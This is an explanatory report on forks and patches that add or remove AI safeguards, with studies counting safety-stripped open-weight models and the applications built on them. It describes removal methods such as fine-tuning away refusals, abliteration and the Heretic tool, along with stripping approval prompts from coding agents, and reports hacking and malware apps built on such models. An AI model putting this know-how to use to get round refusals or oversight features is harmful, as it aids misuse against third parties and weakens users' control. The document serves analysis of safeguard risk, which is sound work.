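# Forks and patches that restore or remove AI safety features

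## What are forks, patches and AI safety features?

A fork is a copy of a software project or AI model that other people develop separately from the original. A patch is a smaller change that a user applies to somebody else's software and usually has to reapply after each update. Programmers have used both for decades, and people now use them on AI tools. The vendor, which is the company or team that releases a tool, decides its default behaviour, meaning how it behaves if the user changes nothing. The default normally includes some safeguards, which are features meant to prevent harmful use or harmful action. For example, a chatbot may refuse to help make a nerve agent, an image generator may have a nudity filter, and a coding agent (an AI program that reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer) may ask for consent before it deletes a folder.

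Some people who dislike a tool's defaults restore a safeguard that the vendor removed, or add one that the tool never had. For example, when Anthropic removed file names from the display of its coding agent, Claude Code, a developer built a tool to bring them back. Others remove safeguards. Their best-known products are safety-stripped models, which no longer refuse requests and which their makers call "uncensored" or, after one technique, "abliterated". How much anyone can change depends on what the vendor released and where in the tool the safeguard is.

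### Forks, patches and add-ons

On GitHub, the dominant site for sharing open-source code, anyone can copy a public project with a click. GitHub's help page *Forks* defines a fork as a repository (a project's files and their history) that starts as a copy of another, the upstream repository. "Upstream" is now the general term for the original that a fork or patch is based on.

Most of these copies are not meant to become separate projects. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, distinguish social forks, which people often make to write a change and offer it to the original project, from hard forks, which start a new line of development, typically under a new name. They counted more than 114,120 GitHub projects with over 50 forks each as of June 2019, or at least 5.7 million copies, and found 15,306 hard forks. Some people fork a project just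 to bookmark it. A large fork count is therefore poor evidence that anybody maintains a changed version.

The line between the two kinds is blurry. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and found that many hard forks began as social ones and diverged without anyone planning it. The same could happen with a safeguard. For example, a user might copy an agent's code, add back a missing log and offer the change to the vendor. If the vendor declines, the user can drop the idea or maintain the copy alone.

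A patch stores a change without a full copy of the software. It is traditionally a short text file that lists the lines to delete and insert, with a little of the surrounding code so that a program can find the right place. If the vendor's next update rewrites those lines, the patch no longer fits and somebody has to redo it. A fork keeps its changes when the vendor updates the original, but it gets the vendor's bug and security fixes only when its owner merges them in.

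A separate add-on leaves the original code unchanged and plugs into it or runs alongside it. One example is *stable diffusion webui nsfw censor*, an extension for a popular interface to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Users install it from within the interface, and it replaces sexual or otherwise "non-worksafe" pictures with black squares. Of the three, an add-on usually takes the least work to maintain, but it can do only what the original tool allows.

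### What the vendor hands over

Vendors of open-source software publish the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it, including any safeguards written into it. This permission is hard to take back in practice. According to GitHub, if the owner of a public repository deletes it, an active public fork becomes the new upstream for the remaining copies, and if the owner makes it private, its public forks stay public.

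AI models differ from ordinary software because their behaviour comes mainly from their weights, the numbers set in training, rather than from code that someone wrote. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Full open source requires more than this. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the code, data and parameters, under legal terms that the organisation approves. Most public releases do not meet that definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama models as an example, since they have restrictive licence conditions and come without training code.

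The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects to open-weight releases benefiting from open source's good reputation. Users can run an open-weight model or train it further, but they cannot customise it as fully as they could a program with its source code. He is right that this limits efforts to rebuild or greatly improve a model, but it matters much less for safeguards, because removing a refusal does not require the original training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can undo any model's safeguards. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Redistributors, who repackage other people's models and often compress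 them to run on ordinary computers, then spread both the originals and the altered versions.

Claude Code is an example of a middle case, a closed program that runs on the user's own machine. The model stays on servers, and the user installs the "harness", the software that connects the model to files and commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the harness also carries guardrails and instructions that govern the agent's behaviour. Vendors of closed code typically scramble the source before they ship it, so users can run the program but not read its source. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a file that let outsiders recover the readable version, and, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an intern at a blockchain company published it.

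The leak let developers read Claude Code's source code but gave them no licence to fork it. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page reserves all rights, and companies that build Claude Code into their own products must run it unmodified, with each end user signing in with their own credentials. Anthropic can also change the form in which it distributes the program. According to its *Changelog*, the command-line tool switched on April 17, 2026 to a native binary, which is machine code for a particular type of computer and is generally harder for people to read and patch than a script. A determined user may still alter a closed program, but would have no licence to distribute the result and no assurance that the change would survive the next update.

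### Where safeguards sit

Vendors think of safeguards in layers. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* lists four: the model, a safety system around it, the application, and "positioning", which means documentation and user education. That scheme helps someone building a product, but sorting safeguards by who holds them is more useful for working out what a user can change.

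Some safety features are part of the model's weights. Trained refusals are the main example, but a vendor can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A user who has the weights can strengthen or weaken these safeguards. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) describes adding new safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) to existing open-weight models.

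Other safety features are part of the ordinary code around the model, such as a filter that checks each answer or picture before the user sees it, or a step that adds a watermark to generated audio. When this code comes with a downloadable model, the protection works only if the user chooses to keep it. Casper and colleagues say such filters are valuable to release but trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

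Coding agents have a further layer in their interface and instructions. It includes standing instructions for the model, a display of what the agent is doing, and the approval prompt, which requests the user's consent before the agent acts ("auto-approve" skips it). Many of these are oversight features, meaning that they let a person see, approve or stop what the system does. An approval prompt mostly protects the user from the agent, whereas a refusal mostly protects other people from the user.

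The last group of safety features is on the vendor's servers. It covers filters on a hosted model, monitoring for misuse, identity checks and the power to close an account. None of this is included with the weights when a vendor publishes a model. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) stated that some developers would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted service.

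So users can fork only what they hold. The table applies that rule to both directions.

| Where the safeguard sits | Restoring or adding it | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Researchers train an open-weight model to resist jailbreaks | Someone fine-tunes an open-weight model until it stops refusing |
| Code around the model | An extension blacks out sexual images from Stable Diffusion | A user disables the output filter supplied with a downloaded model |
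| An agent's interface and instructions | A separate tool shows the file names that Claude Code hides | A fork of an open-source agent runs commands without an approval prompt |
| Server-side | **Forking cannot reach this:** misuse monitoring that the vendor has switched off | **Forking cannot reach this:** the content filter on a hosted model |

A feature's row can depend on how the vendor releases it. A content filter belongs in the bottom row if Microsoft runs it on its own cloud, and in the second if it is part of a download. Vendors make that choice at release and cannot easily reverse it, because the rule also applies to them. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done that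 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

Using a hosted model adds two complications. First, users can put their own filter or log between the vendor's server and their screen, which adds protection on their side without changing the server. Second, a fork of the program on the user's machine still has to sign in to a vendor's service. Anthropic bars outside developers from routing requests through its customers' subscription plans and reserves the right to enforce this without notice, so someone could have all of an agent's code and still lose access to the model it depends on.

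### What counts as a safeguard?

Vendors bundle safeguards with other things, and people who fork a tool often remove or restore the whole bundle. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of an expert meeting at Columbia University, uses "safeguards" broadly to include usage policies and content moderation as well as refusals and safety training. Under a narrower definition, a feature meant to prevent harmful use or harmful action, several common targets of forks may not qualify.

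Telemetry is the usage data that a program sends back to its vendor. Microsoft lists it among the components of responsible operation, close to a mechanism for finding and blocking people who misuse a system. But the signals Microsoft describes concern whether users are satisfied and able to use the product as intended, which is closer to product research than to safety. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that the leaked source contained code that appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration. It is hard to name a harm that this scanning alone prevents. Monitoring that catches someone preparing a cyberattack has a clearer safety purpose, but a privacy-minded user who cuts off all reporting to the vendor may disable both kinds.

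Political censorship is harder to separate from safety because the mechanism can be the same. A model trained to refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 does so in much the same way that it refuses questions about nerve agents. Few people outside the censoring government would call the first refusal a safeguard, but a change that suppresses refusals in general does not distinguish between the two. Someone who wanted only to discuss Chinese history may therefore end up with a model that also helps with nerve agents.

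Much of the argument over filters for sexual images, violence and coarse language is about taste. The extension *sd webui nudenet nsfw censor* offers a convenience by letting users choose which body parts to cover, and is advertised as handy for posting pictures on social media. But not every nudity filter is a matter of prudishness, since modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. A filter's value as a safeguard depends on what it blocks and who would be harmed without it.

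A display of running costs is meant to protect a budget, but it can also help a user oversee an agent, because a sudden jump in spending may be the first sign that the agent has gone off course.

Better definitions would settle some of this, but not all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that people disagree about what models should and should not output, and that no system can match everyone's preferences equally. Its example is a family divided over euthanasia for a comatose relative, where some readers would find a cautious answer responsible and others would find it evasive. A safeguard also often burdens someone other than the person it protects. If a chatbot refuses to write a novelist's villain in order to protect strangers, the novelist has some reason to call the refusal censorship, but the strangers have no say in which version of the model the novelist downloads.

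## What became of earlier software forks?

Developers forked software for decades before there were AI tools, and researchers have traced what happened to thousands of those forks. Many lasted for years, and some replaced the original project, but few kept incorporating the original's later changes, including its security fixes. This is a particular problem for a fork that exists only to reverse a default, because its users want everything else to match the original.

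### What the studies counted

*A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) searched about 1,500 pages of the English Wikipedia for significant forks. It counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, its own website and tools, and a separate group of developers, which left 220. The most common reason for forking was technical (27.3%), typically a feature that the original's developers would not accept. In 20.0% of cases, the original project had stopped or looked likely to. Other forks were started to make development more responsive to the community (13.2%), because of legal trouble such as a licence dispute (10.9%), to serve a company's commercial strategy (9.1%), or after the developers fell out (7.3%).

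Some forks in the technical category came from disputes over defaults. Carrier, for example, began because the developers of the chat program Pidgin refused to let users resize the box they typed in. Robles and González-Barahona classed it as technical but thought the disagreement was about more than the technical issue.

*To Fork or Not to Fork* (Nyman and Mikkonen, 2011) examined the motives that developers gave for forks on SourceForge, a hosting site popular before GitHub. Close to half of the forks changed the program's content, by adding to it or tailoring it to a particular group of users. Another quarter moved the program to new hardware or software, or improved it technically. In both studies, a minority of forks were motivated by protest against the people who ran the original.

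In the Wikipedia sample, both projects survived in 43.6% of cases, only the fork in 29.8%, only the original in 13.8% and neither in 8.7%. Only 3.2% of forks merged back. The fork alone survived in 65 cases, but in 44 of them the original had already been abandoned, or seemed about to be, when the fork began. Excluding those 44, 21 forks outlived their original and 30 died while the original continued. The sample also overrepresents successful forks, since a fork that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear in Wikipedia.

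Zhou and colleagues found far less coexistence in their count of hard forks on GitHub, which included many obscure ones. They required only three "stars", which users give to projects that interest them, and some signs of independent development. Of the 14,254 forks that started from an active project, they classed 51% as outliving the original and 44% as failing to. Both projects stayed active in only 5% of cases. Forks that tried to revive a dead project did fairly well, with 60% staying active for more than two quarters. Outliving the original shows little if the original was about to stop anyway, and some of the forks that were active in 2019 will have died since.

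Attitudes toward forking changed along with the tools. In the 1990s and 2000s, many developers saw it as a last resort that split communities and caused bad feeling. The developers Zhou and colleagues interviewed mostly saw it as normal, and several owners of hard forks said they were serving different users rather than competing.

Many developers tried to change the original project before forking it. In *Variant Forks*, Businge, Zerouali and colleagues (2022) surveyed 105 people who maintained active forks alongside active originals. One had offered a large change in February 2018, which drew 218 comments and was still waiting for a decision in October 2021. Another team forked a project because its maintainer did not answer, then closed the fork when he accepted their fixes about a month later. The economist Albert Hirschman would call this trying voice (complaint) before exit (leaving).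 Most of the forks' creators (82%) had not been maintainers of the original.

### Forks that competed and forks that reversed a default

The best-known forks set out to replace or rival the original. Others aim to stay almost identical to it while removing something that some users dislike, so they are more like the forks of AI tools in this report.

| Fork and original | Start and cause | Main contributors | What happened |
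|---|---|---|---|
| X.Org, from XFree86 (draws windows on Linux screens) | 2004: a new licence conflicted with that of much other free software | Most of the original's developers | Replaced the original |
| LibreOffice, from OpenOffice.org | 2010: distrust of Oracle, which had bought the original's owner | Volunteers and staff of several software companies | Active; the original gets only occasional releases |
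| Valkey, from Redis (a database) | 2024: a licence that restricted competing cloud services | Former Redis maintainers and staff of cloud companies | Both active |
| OpenTofu, from Terraform (sets up cloud servers) | 2023: a licence that restricted competing products | Staff of companies that build on Terraform | Both active |
| VSCodium, from Microsoft's code editor VS Code | 2018: telemetry and licence terms in Microsoft's download | Volunteers | Active; follows the original's releases |
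| ungoogled-chromium, from Google's browser Chromium | 2015: built-in connections to Google services | Volunteers | Active; follows the original's releases |
| Tenacity, from the audio editor Audacity | 2021: planned telemetry and a new privacy notice | A few volunteers | Occasional releases; the original remains far more active |

X.Org is the clearest case of a fork replacing the original. Zhou and colleagues recount that most developers and users adopted it quickly and that development of XFree86 then ceased. LibreOffice overtook the original, now called Apache OpenOffice, more slowly. The foundation behind LibreOffice has estimated that it has about 200 million users, while Apache OpenOffice had passed 300 million downloads by 2020. These figures aren't comparable because one person may download a program many times, and many of the downloads date from years when OpenOffice was better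 known. Release activity is better evidence that LibreOffice is ahead.

Valkey and OpenTofu had rich backers from the start. Amazon and Google sell hosted databases, so they had a commercial reason to pay engineers to maintain Valkey, a version of Redis they could use freely. Few forks have such backing. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) describes vendors' moves to non-open licences as rare and recent, and forks in response as rarer still.

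VSCodium needs far fewer resources. Microsoft publishes most of VS Code's source under a permissive licence, but the ready-made program that most people download has different terms and telemetry switched on. VSCodium's volunteers maintain scripts that fetch Microsoft's source, apply a set of patches, turn telemetry off and build the result. They do not call it a fork. Microsoft reserves its extension marketplace for its own products, so VSCodium users rely on another one with a smaller selection. The volunteers behind ungoogled-chromium also publish patches and build scripts rather than developing a separate browser. Neither project has good user counts, partly because both remove the reporting that would provide them.

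Tenacity, a fork of the audio editor Audacity, had a harder start. In May 2021 Audacity's new owner, Muse Group, proposed adding opt-in telemetry that would use services from Google and Yandex. It dropped the plan the same month after protests. A new privacy notice in July restarted the dispute, and several forks appeared. Tenacity attracted the most attention, but its founder left within weeks after harassment over the choice of a name. Other volunteers took over and developed it as a separate editor, so they had to maintain the whole program.

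### What went with survival

The successful rivals attracted people who already knew the code. X.Org got most of XFree86's developers, and Valkey got experienced Redis maintainers and companies that would pay them. The two successful reversals had neither advantage, but they changed little of the code and automated most of the work. The defaults they objected to also stayed in place, as Microsoft still ships telemetry and Google still builds its services into Chromium. Muse Group, by contrast, dropped the most contested part of its plan before Tenacity existed.

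These are correlations, and the influence could run the other way. Developers may join a fork because it already looks likely to last, and companies tend to rescue software that was valuable before the split. The interviews and surveys cannot show which way the influence runs because they mostly reached people whose forks were still alive. Businge and colleagues chose only active forks and heard back from 14% of the maintainers they contacted. The larger GitHub dataset does include dead forks, but it records activity rather than money, skill or motive. None of these studies separates forks that reversed a default from other forks, so the case for small, automated changes rests on a few well-known examples. That case is still plausible, because upkeep accounts for most of the effort a fork requires.

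### What upkeep involves

A fork's maintainer has to track changes to the original project. The maintainer can then merge all the new changes into the fork, rebase by reapplying the fork's own changes on top of the newest original version, or cherry-pick a single change, such as a bug fix. VSCodium does something close to a rebase for every release.

Most forks do not regularly exchange code with their originals. In *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems*, Businge, Openja and colleagues (2022) looked for code passing in either direction between originals and forks that had their own listing in an app store or package registry, which is good evidence that the forks were meant to be separate products. The most common method, merging or rebasing outside GitHub's own tools, appeared in 33% of Android pairs, 18% of .NET pairs and 11% of JavaScript pairs.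 Cherry-picking appeared in 9%, 2.5% and 0.9%, respectively. On GitHub as a whole, Zhou and colleagues found that only about one hard fork in six had ever exchanged changes with its original.

Many maintainers want to keep their forks more up to date. Several told Zhou and colleagues that they were interested in the original's changes but had not taken any for a long time. One said the fork had drifted too far to take more than minor improvements. Another had updated too often and ended up with half-finished features. Some forks don't need to keep up because they serve a different purpose.

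The second job is to resolve conflicts, which arise when both sides have changed the same part of the code. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the text editor Vim and its fork Neovim. In January 2021 Vim's developers fixed a bug that caused an error when a user set an option to "false". Neovim had inherited the bug, but its developers had since changed the surrounding conditions and the type of one variable, so the standard tool could not apply Vim's patch. A person had to find the matching place and rewrite the fix, which reached Neovim 568 days after Vim.

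A maintainer can see when a patch conflicts with a new version, but a patch can also apply without any error and no longer do its job. If a patch logs every file an agent opens, and the vendor adds a second way to open files, the patch would still produce a log, but files opened the second way would be missing. A user who relied on that log might be worse off than one who knew there was no log. So the maintainer has to test each version as well as build it.

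To release the fork, the maintainer then compiles it for each operating system and, ideally, signs it. A digital signature lets a user's computer check who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. Windows and macOS warn users about programs from unrecognised developers, and macOS may block them. The fork also needs its own way to deliver updates. Users have to trust a volunteer as much as they would trust the vendor, since whoever builds the program could add something harmful to it.

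### How late security fixes arrive

Security fixes are the most urgent part of maintaining a fork, because attackers can use a vendor's published fix to find the flaw in any fork that has not yet applied the fix.

Even a well-run fork can be slow to adopt changes from the original project. Neovim's developers had copied 6,487 Vim patches by August 2023, and Pan and colleagues found that about half took more than 180 days. Security fixes were faster, with a median of 37 days, but over a quarter of them took more than three months. One serious flaw stayed in Neovim for 64 days after its public disclosure, which included a working demonstration of the attack. About a quarter of Vim's security patches had not reached Neovim, though some may not have been needed there. Public databases listed the flaws only under Vim's name, so a Neovim user who searched for their own editor would not have found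 them.

Forks of the same project can differ a lot in how quickly they patch. *BlockScope* (2022) measured how long forks of Bitcoin took to release its fixes. DigiByte kept up with Bitcoin's schedule, while Dash released about 80% of its fixes with a delay of more than 800 days. All of these projects handled money and so had a strong reason to patch, but that was evidently not enough to ensure that they did so promptly.

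The largest survey, *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025), used an archive of public code from many hosting sites. It started with 7,162 projects that had known vulnerabilities and found 1.7 million forks whose latest version appeared to lack at least one fix. That number exaggerates the danger, because most of those forks are probably dormant copies, and only 1,364 passed a test of popularity. The researchers then checked 195 pairs of a fork and a serious vulnerability by hand. The fix was missing in 135 of them, although two forks accounted for more than half of the pairs. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

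Of 13 responses from maintainers, nine confirmed the problem. Sony's community version of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones was patched within days, but most of those who replied told Lefeuvre and colleagues that they lacked the resources to make a fix. Someone who forks a coding agent to restore a safeguard could also struggle to patch flaws, which are dangerous in an agent that can run commands. The fork might then be less safe overall, even with the safeguard restored.

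### Code needs upkeep, but weights mostly do not

A simple example shows how the work adds up. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a vendor releases 150 versions of a tool each year, that one release in five breaks a user's patch, and that each repair takes two hours:

150 releases × 1/5 × 2 hours = 60 hours a year

That is a week and a half of full-time work to keep one small change, not counting testing and signing. Somebody with a strong reason might do it for a year or two, but many people would give up.

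The maintainer could save time by updating once a month. If each release independently has a one-in-five chance of breaking the patch, a month's 12 or 13 releases have about a 94% chance of breaking it. If one two-hour repair is still enough each time, the yearly total falls to about 23 hours. But users would wait up to a month for security fixes, and a larger batch of changes may well take longer to repair. Sharing the patch helps more. If 1,000 people use it, 60 hours of maintenance a year comes to less than four minutes per user, although someone still has to volunteer to do the work.

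AI should also reduce the time needed to carry over patches. A tool that Pan and colleagues built around a language model correctly carried over 42.3% of 310 Vim patches to Neovim. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so a simple patch may already take less than the two hours in the example. The maintainer would still have to check that the safeguard works.

Unlike a software fork, an altered weight file needs no maintenance once somebody has changed the model and uploaded the result. The file contains the whole model, so the vendor's next release cannot break it. The program that runs the model does need updates, but its developers make those for all their users.

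An altered model file does become outdated when a better model appears, and anyone who wants both the new abilities and the change has to alter the new model too. If each alteration took 10 hours, keeping up with four new models a year would take 40 hours, not much less than the 60 for the patch. The main difference is that when a patch is abandoned, its users must either give up the change or stay on an old version of the tool, with whatever security flaws it has, whereas users of an abandoned model keep what they had. Redistributors can also go on copying the model without its maker.

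This favours removing safeguards over restoring oversight, because trained refusals are in the weights, while most oversight features are in code that the vendor keeps updating. But removal doesn't always take less work. A developer who strips the approval prompts from a coding agent has the same upkeep as one who adds a log, and a researcher who trains an open-weight model to refuse more requests only has to do so once per model.

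## How widely are models with safeguards removed made and used?

People have uploaded thousands of language models with their safeguards removed to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and the rate at which people make them rose sharply in late 2025. Their recorded downloads total tens of millions, though some unaltered models have each been downloaded that many times. Nobody knows how many people use the altered versions, and the evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal.

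### From hobby projects to automated tools

Some early open-weight models, such as GPT-J, came without refusal training. In 2023 hobbyists began to remove refusals from models that had them, usually by retraining the models on examples that contained no refusals. One of the best known was Eric Hartford, a software developer who released "uncensored" versions of a model called WizardLM and later the Dolphin family. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including compressed copies.

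A quicker approach, abliteration, spread in 2024. Andrew Arditi and other researchers had found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). People could then suppress refusals by editing the model's weights, without retraining it. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. It also cites research by NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods.

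Before tools for removing safeguards matured, the main obstacle was skill rather than cost. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a large model for under $200 with 2024 technology. In November 2025, Heretic, a free program by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automated abliteration and made it accessible to people who knew little about how models work inside.

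10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of uncensored models after Heretic's release. The security company found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the original uncensored models uploaded that month. Producers uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. One account used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

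Heretic probably did not cause the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period after its release, people were still making about 155 models a month by other means, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models, since there is no sign of how their makers altered a fifth of all originals. Output was also already growing before Heretic, so the rate just before its release was probably higher than 89.

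The tool seems to have kept more people publishing models. About 49% of its users published only one, compared with 69–75% of people who used retraining methods.

### Why the counts differ

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published, finding 17,727 candidates. The researchers used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to sort them and reject false matches. This removed 30% and left 12,360 repositories dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies. The rest were 547 merges, which blend several models into one, and 178 malicious datasets.

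Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgements, and 10a Labs did not measure how many relevant models the search missed, so its totals are estimates that could be too high or too low.

Lin and colleagues relied more on family relationships. For example, if a model's name gives no hint that it is uncensored but its description says it was trained on a dataset full of harmful material, it is probably uncensored too. They labelled 2,436 models, used them to train a program to make this kind of inference, and ran it on 17,104 candidates. The program identified 11,598 as uncensored. They tested a sample of 84 with harmful requests and judged all 84 to be uncensored.

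Sokhansanj used a simpler search, for 18 keywords such as "uncensored" and "role-play", and then filtered out results that didn't appear to be text-generating models. No later step checked whether anyone had removed a safeguard. A model built for role-play may still refuse to explain how to make a bomb, so some of the 8,608 repositories probably don't belong in the count.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
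|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data | March 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Total | 12,360 repositories | 11,598 models | 8,608 repositories |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 | At least 4,609 in the most common compressed format |
| How the researchers sorted candidates | GPT-5, with no human check | A trained program, with a sample tested | Rules that kept text-generating models |
| Downloads | No figures | Mean of 15,461 per model | 43.1 million in total |

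The definitions also differ. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any. Their list contains GPT-J and several of the French company Mistral's own releases, from which nobody had removed safeguards.

Most of the models in the two larger counts were compressed copies of other models. Without those, Lin and colleagues' total falls to about 2,950, which is fairly close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals, though the two counts cover different periods. People had probably made a few thousand distinct uncensored models by early 2026, which redistributors had turned into many more files. Simple tag counts fall between the number of distinct models and the number of files. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

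Many models labeled "uncensored" still refuse some unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 74.1% on average, and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. Compliance among the modified models ranged from 35% to 96%, and the least compliant refused more often than one of the unmodified models did. In Lin and colleagues' tests, uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for ordinary models. Both studies measured how often models answered, and Lin and colleagues also used other language models to rate how harmful the answers were. Neither study measured whether the answers would have helped anyone commit a crime.

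### Downloads are not users

A few very popular models account for much of the mean of 15,461 downloads per model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had almost 20 million downloads, while only about 8% of the models on Lin and colleagues' list had more than 10,000. Seven of the ten most downloaded were Mistral's releases or early models from the research group EleutherAI, all in their original form. Those seven had about 73 million of the list's roughly 179 million downloads. Without them, the mean drops to about 9,200.

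Sokhansanj's figures are more useful for altered models. The thousands of repositories that reported downloads averaged about 5,500 each and totaled 43.1 million, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It would be better to compare each altered model with the model it came from, but none of the three research teams did.

Neither total measures the number of users. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. A developer who starts a new cloud server every morning may download the same file each time, and each download adds to the count. But a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. The figures also exclude copies that people get from other sites or from each other.

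Most of the downloads come from a few accounts. The top five accounts in Sokhansanj's data had 60.6% of them, and the top 20 had 85.8%. The largest, mradermacher, had 21.5%, or more than 9 million.

Sokhansanj estimated that compressed copies made up 47.5% of repositories but 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that they are mostly infrastructure rather than a sign of real use. This is hard to reconcile with the success of mradermacher, an account that specialises in compressed copies. The discrepancy probably arises because Sokhansanj's method treated models without a clear compression label as uncompressed. Compressed copies likely make up much more than 10.1% of actual use.

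### Why the models persist

Most people who redistribute models with safeguards removed did not remove the safeguards themselves. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of producers also redistributed. Of the producers, 61% published just one uncensored model. Redistribution is much more concentrated than production, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies.

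Mradermacher alone published 2,905, or 36%. It describes itself as a team, runs a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. Its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Another of the top three, RichardErkhov, has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 6% are uncensored. A general conversion service like this handles altered models the same way as any others. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate, and they don't need to, because the originals are public.

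Uncensored models made for companies also get copied. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from Dolphin's creator. Redistributors then published 73 copies of it.

If Hugging Face removes a producer's account, the compressed copies on other accounts stay up, and people who have already downloaded a file keep it. Lin and colleagues also found 3,826 of their 11,598 models on at least one of five other hosting platforms, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the profile and models of Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, disappeared from Hugging Face. According to 10a Labs, copies of the account's 936 compressed models remain available elsewhere.

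That protection is uneven. Redistributors made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, but they made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, or more than nine each. Everyone else's models average about 1.9 copies, and some may have none. An obscure model could therefore disappear if its maker's account did, but a popular one almost certainly would not. The heavy reliance on three redistributors is also a weakness, because losing them would greatly slow the supply of new copies, at least until others took over.

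### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and found 1,643 among 44,705 candidates. General chatbots made up 37% of these, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The rest included erotic role-play, storytelling and coding tools.

The number of applications grew on a different schedule from the number of models. Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and 140–188 a month by late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared and at about the time Ollama was maturing. Ollama is a free program that downloads a model from its own catalogue and runs it on the user's computer. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

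The Dolphin models, which power 30% of the applications, show the same pattern. 10a Labs attributes their share mainly to their inclusion in Ollama's catalogue, where a developer can install one with a single command. A developer who wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse needs only one working model, so more alternatives add little if they are harder to install.

The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. Dolphin is also older and better known than most of its rivals, and AI coding tools were making all kinds of software easier to produce in 2025. But the timing rules out Heretic as the cause of the initial surge in applications.

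GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Explicitly malicious applications were those that appeared to be designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. One GitHub user, for instance, maintained a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both built on a Dolphin model.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower malicious share in a smaller collection. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged that only 14, or 6%, were built for malicious services, and said most had benign purposes. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that the researchers considered not safe for work, and none was a hacking or malware tool. One of them, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler and produces toxic speech. The gap between 6% and 25%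 could come from the later date of the 10a Labs data, its broader searches, its definition of malice or mistakes by GPT-5. Without human checks on the 25%, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

Both percentages describe what developers say their software is for. Few of the projects seem to have attracted much interest. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each, and more than a third of those stars went to the 109 applications built on huihui-ai's models. People can use a program without starring it, but these counts give no indication that most of the projects have large audiences.

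Commercial websites may reach more people. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web applications ran on uncensored open-weight models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some fell into more than one category. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service built partly on Dolphin models, had over 14,000 active users according to its Discord page.

### Why people make them

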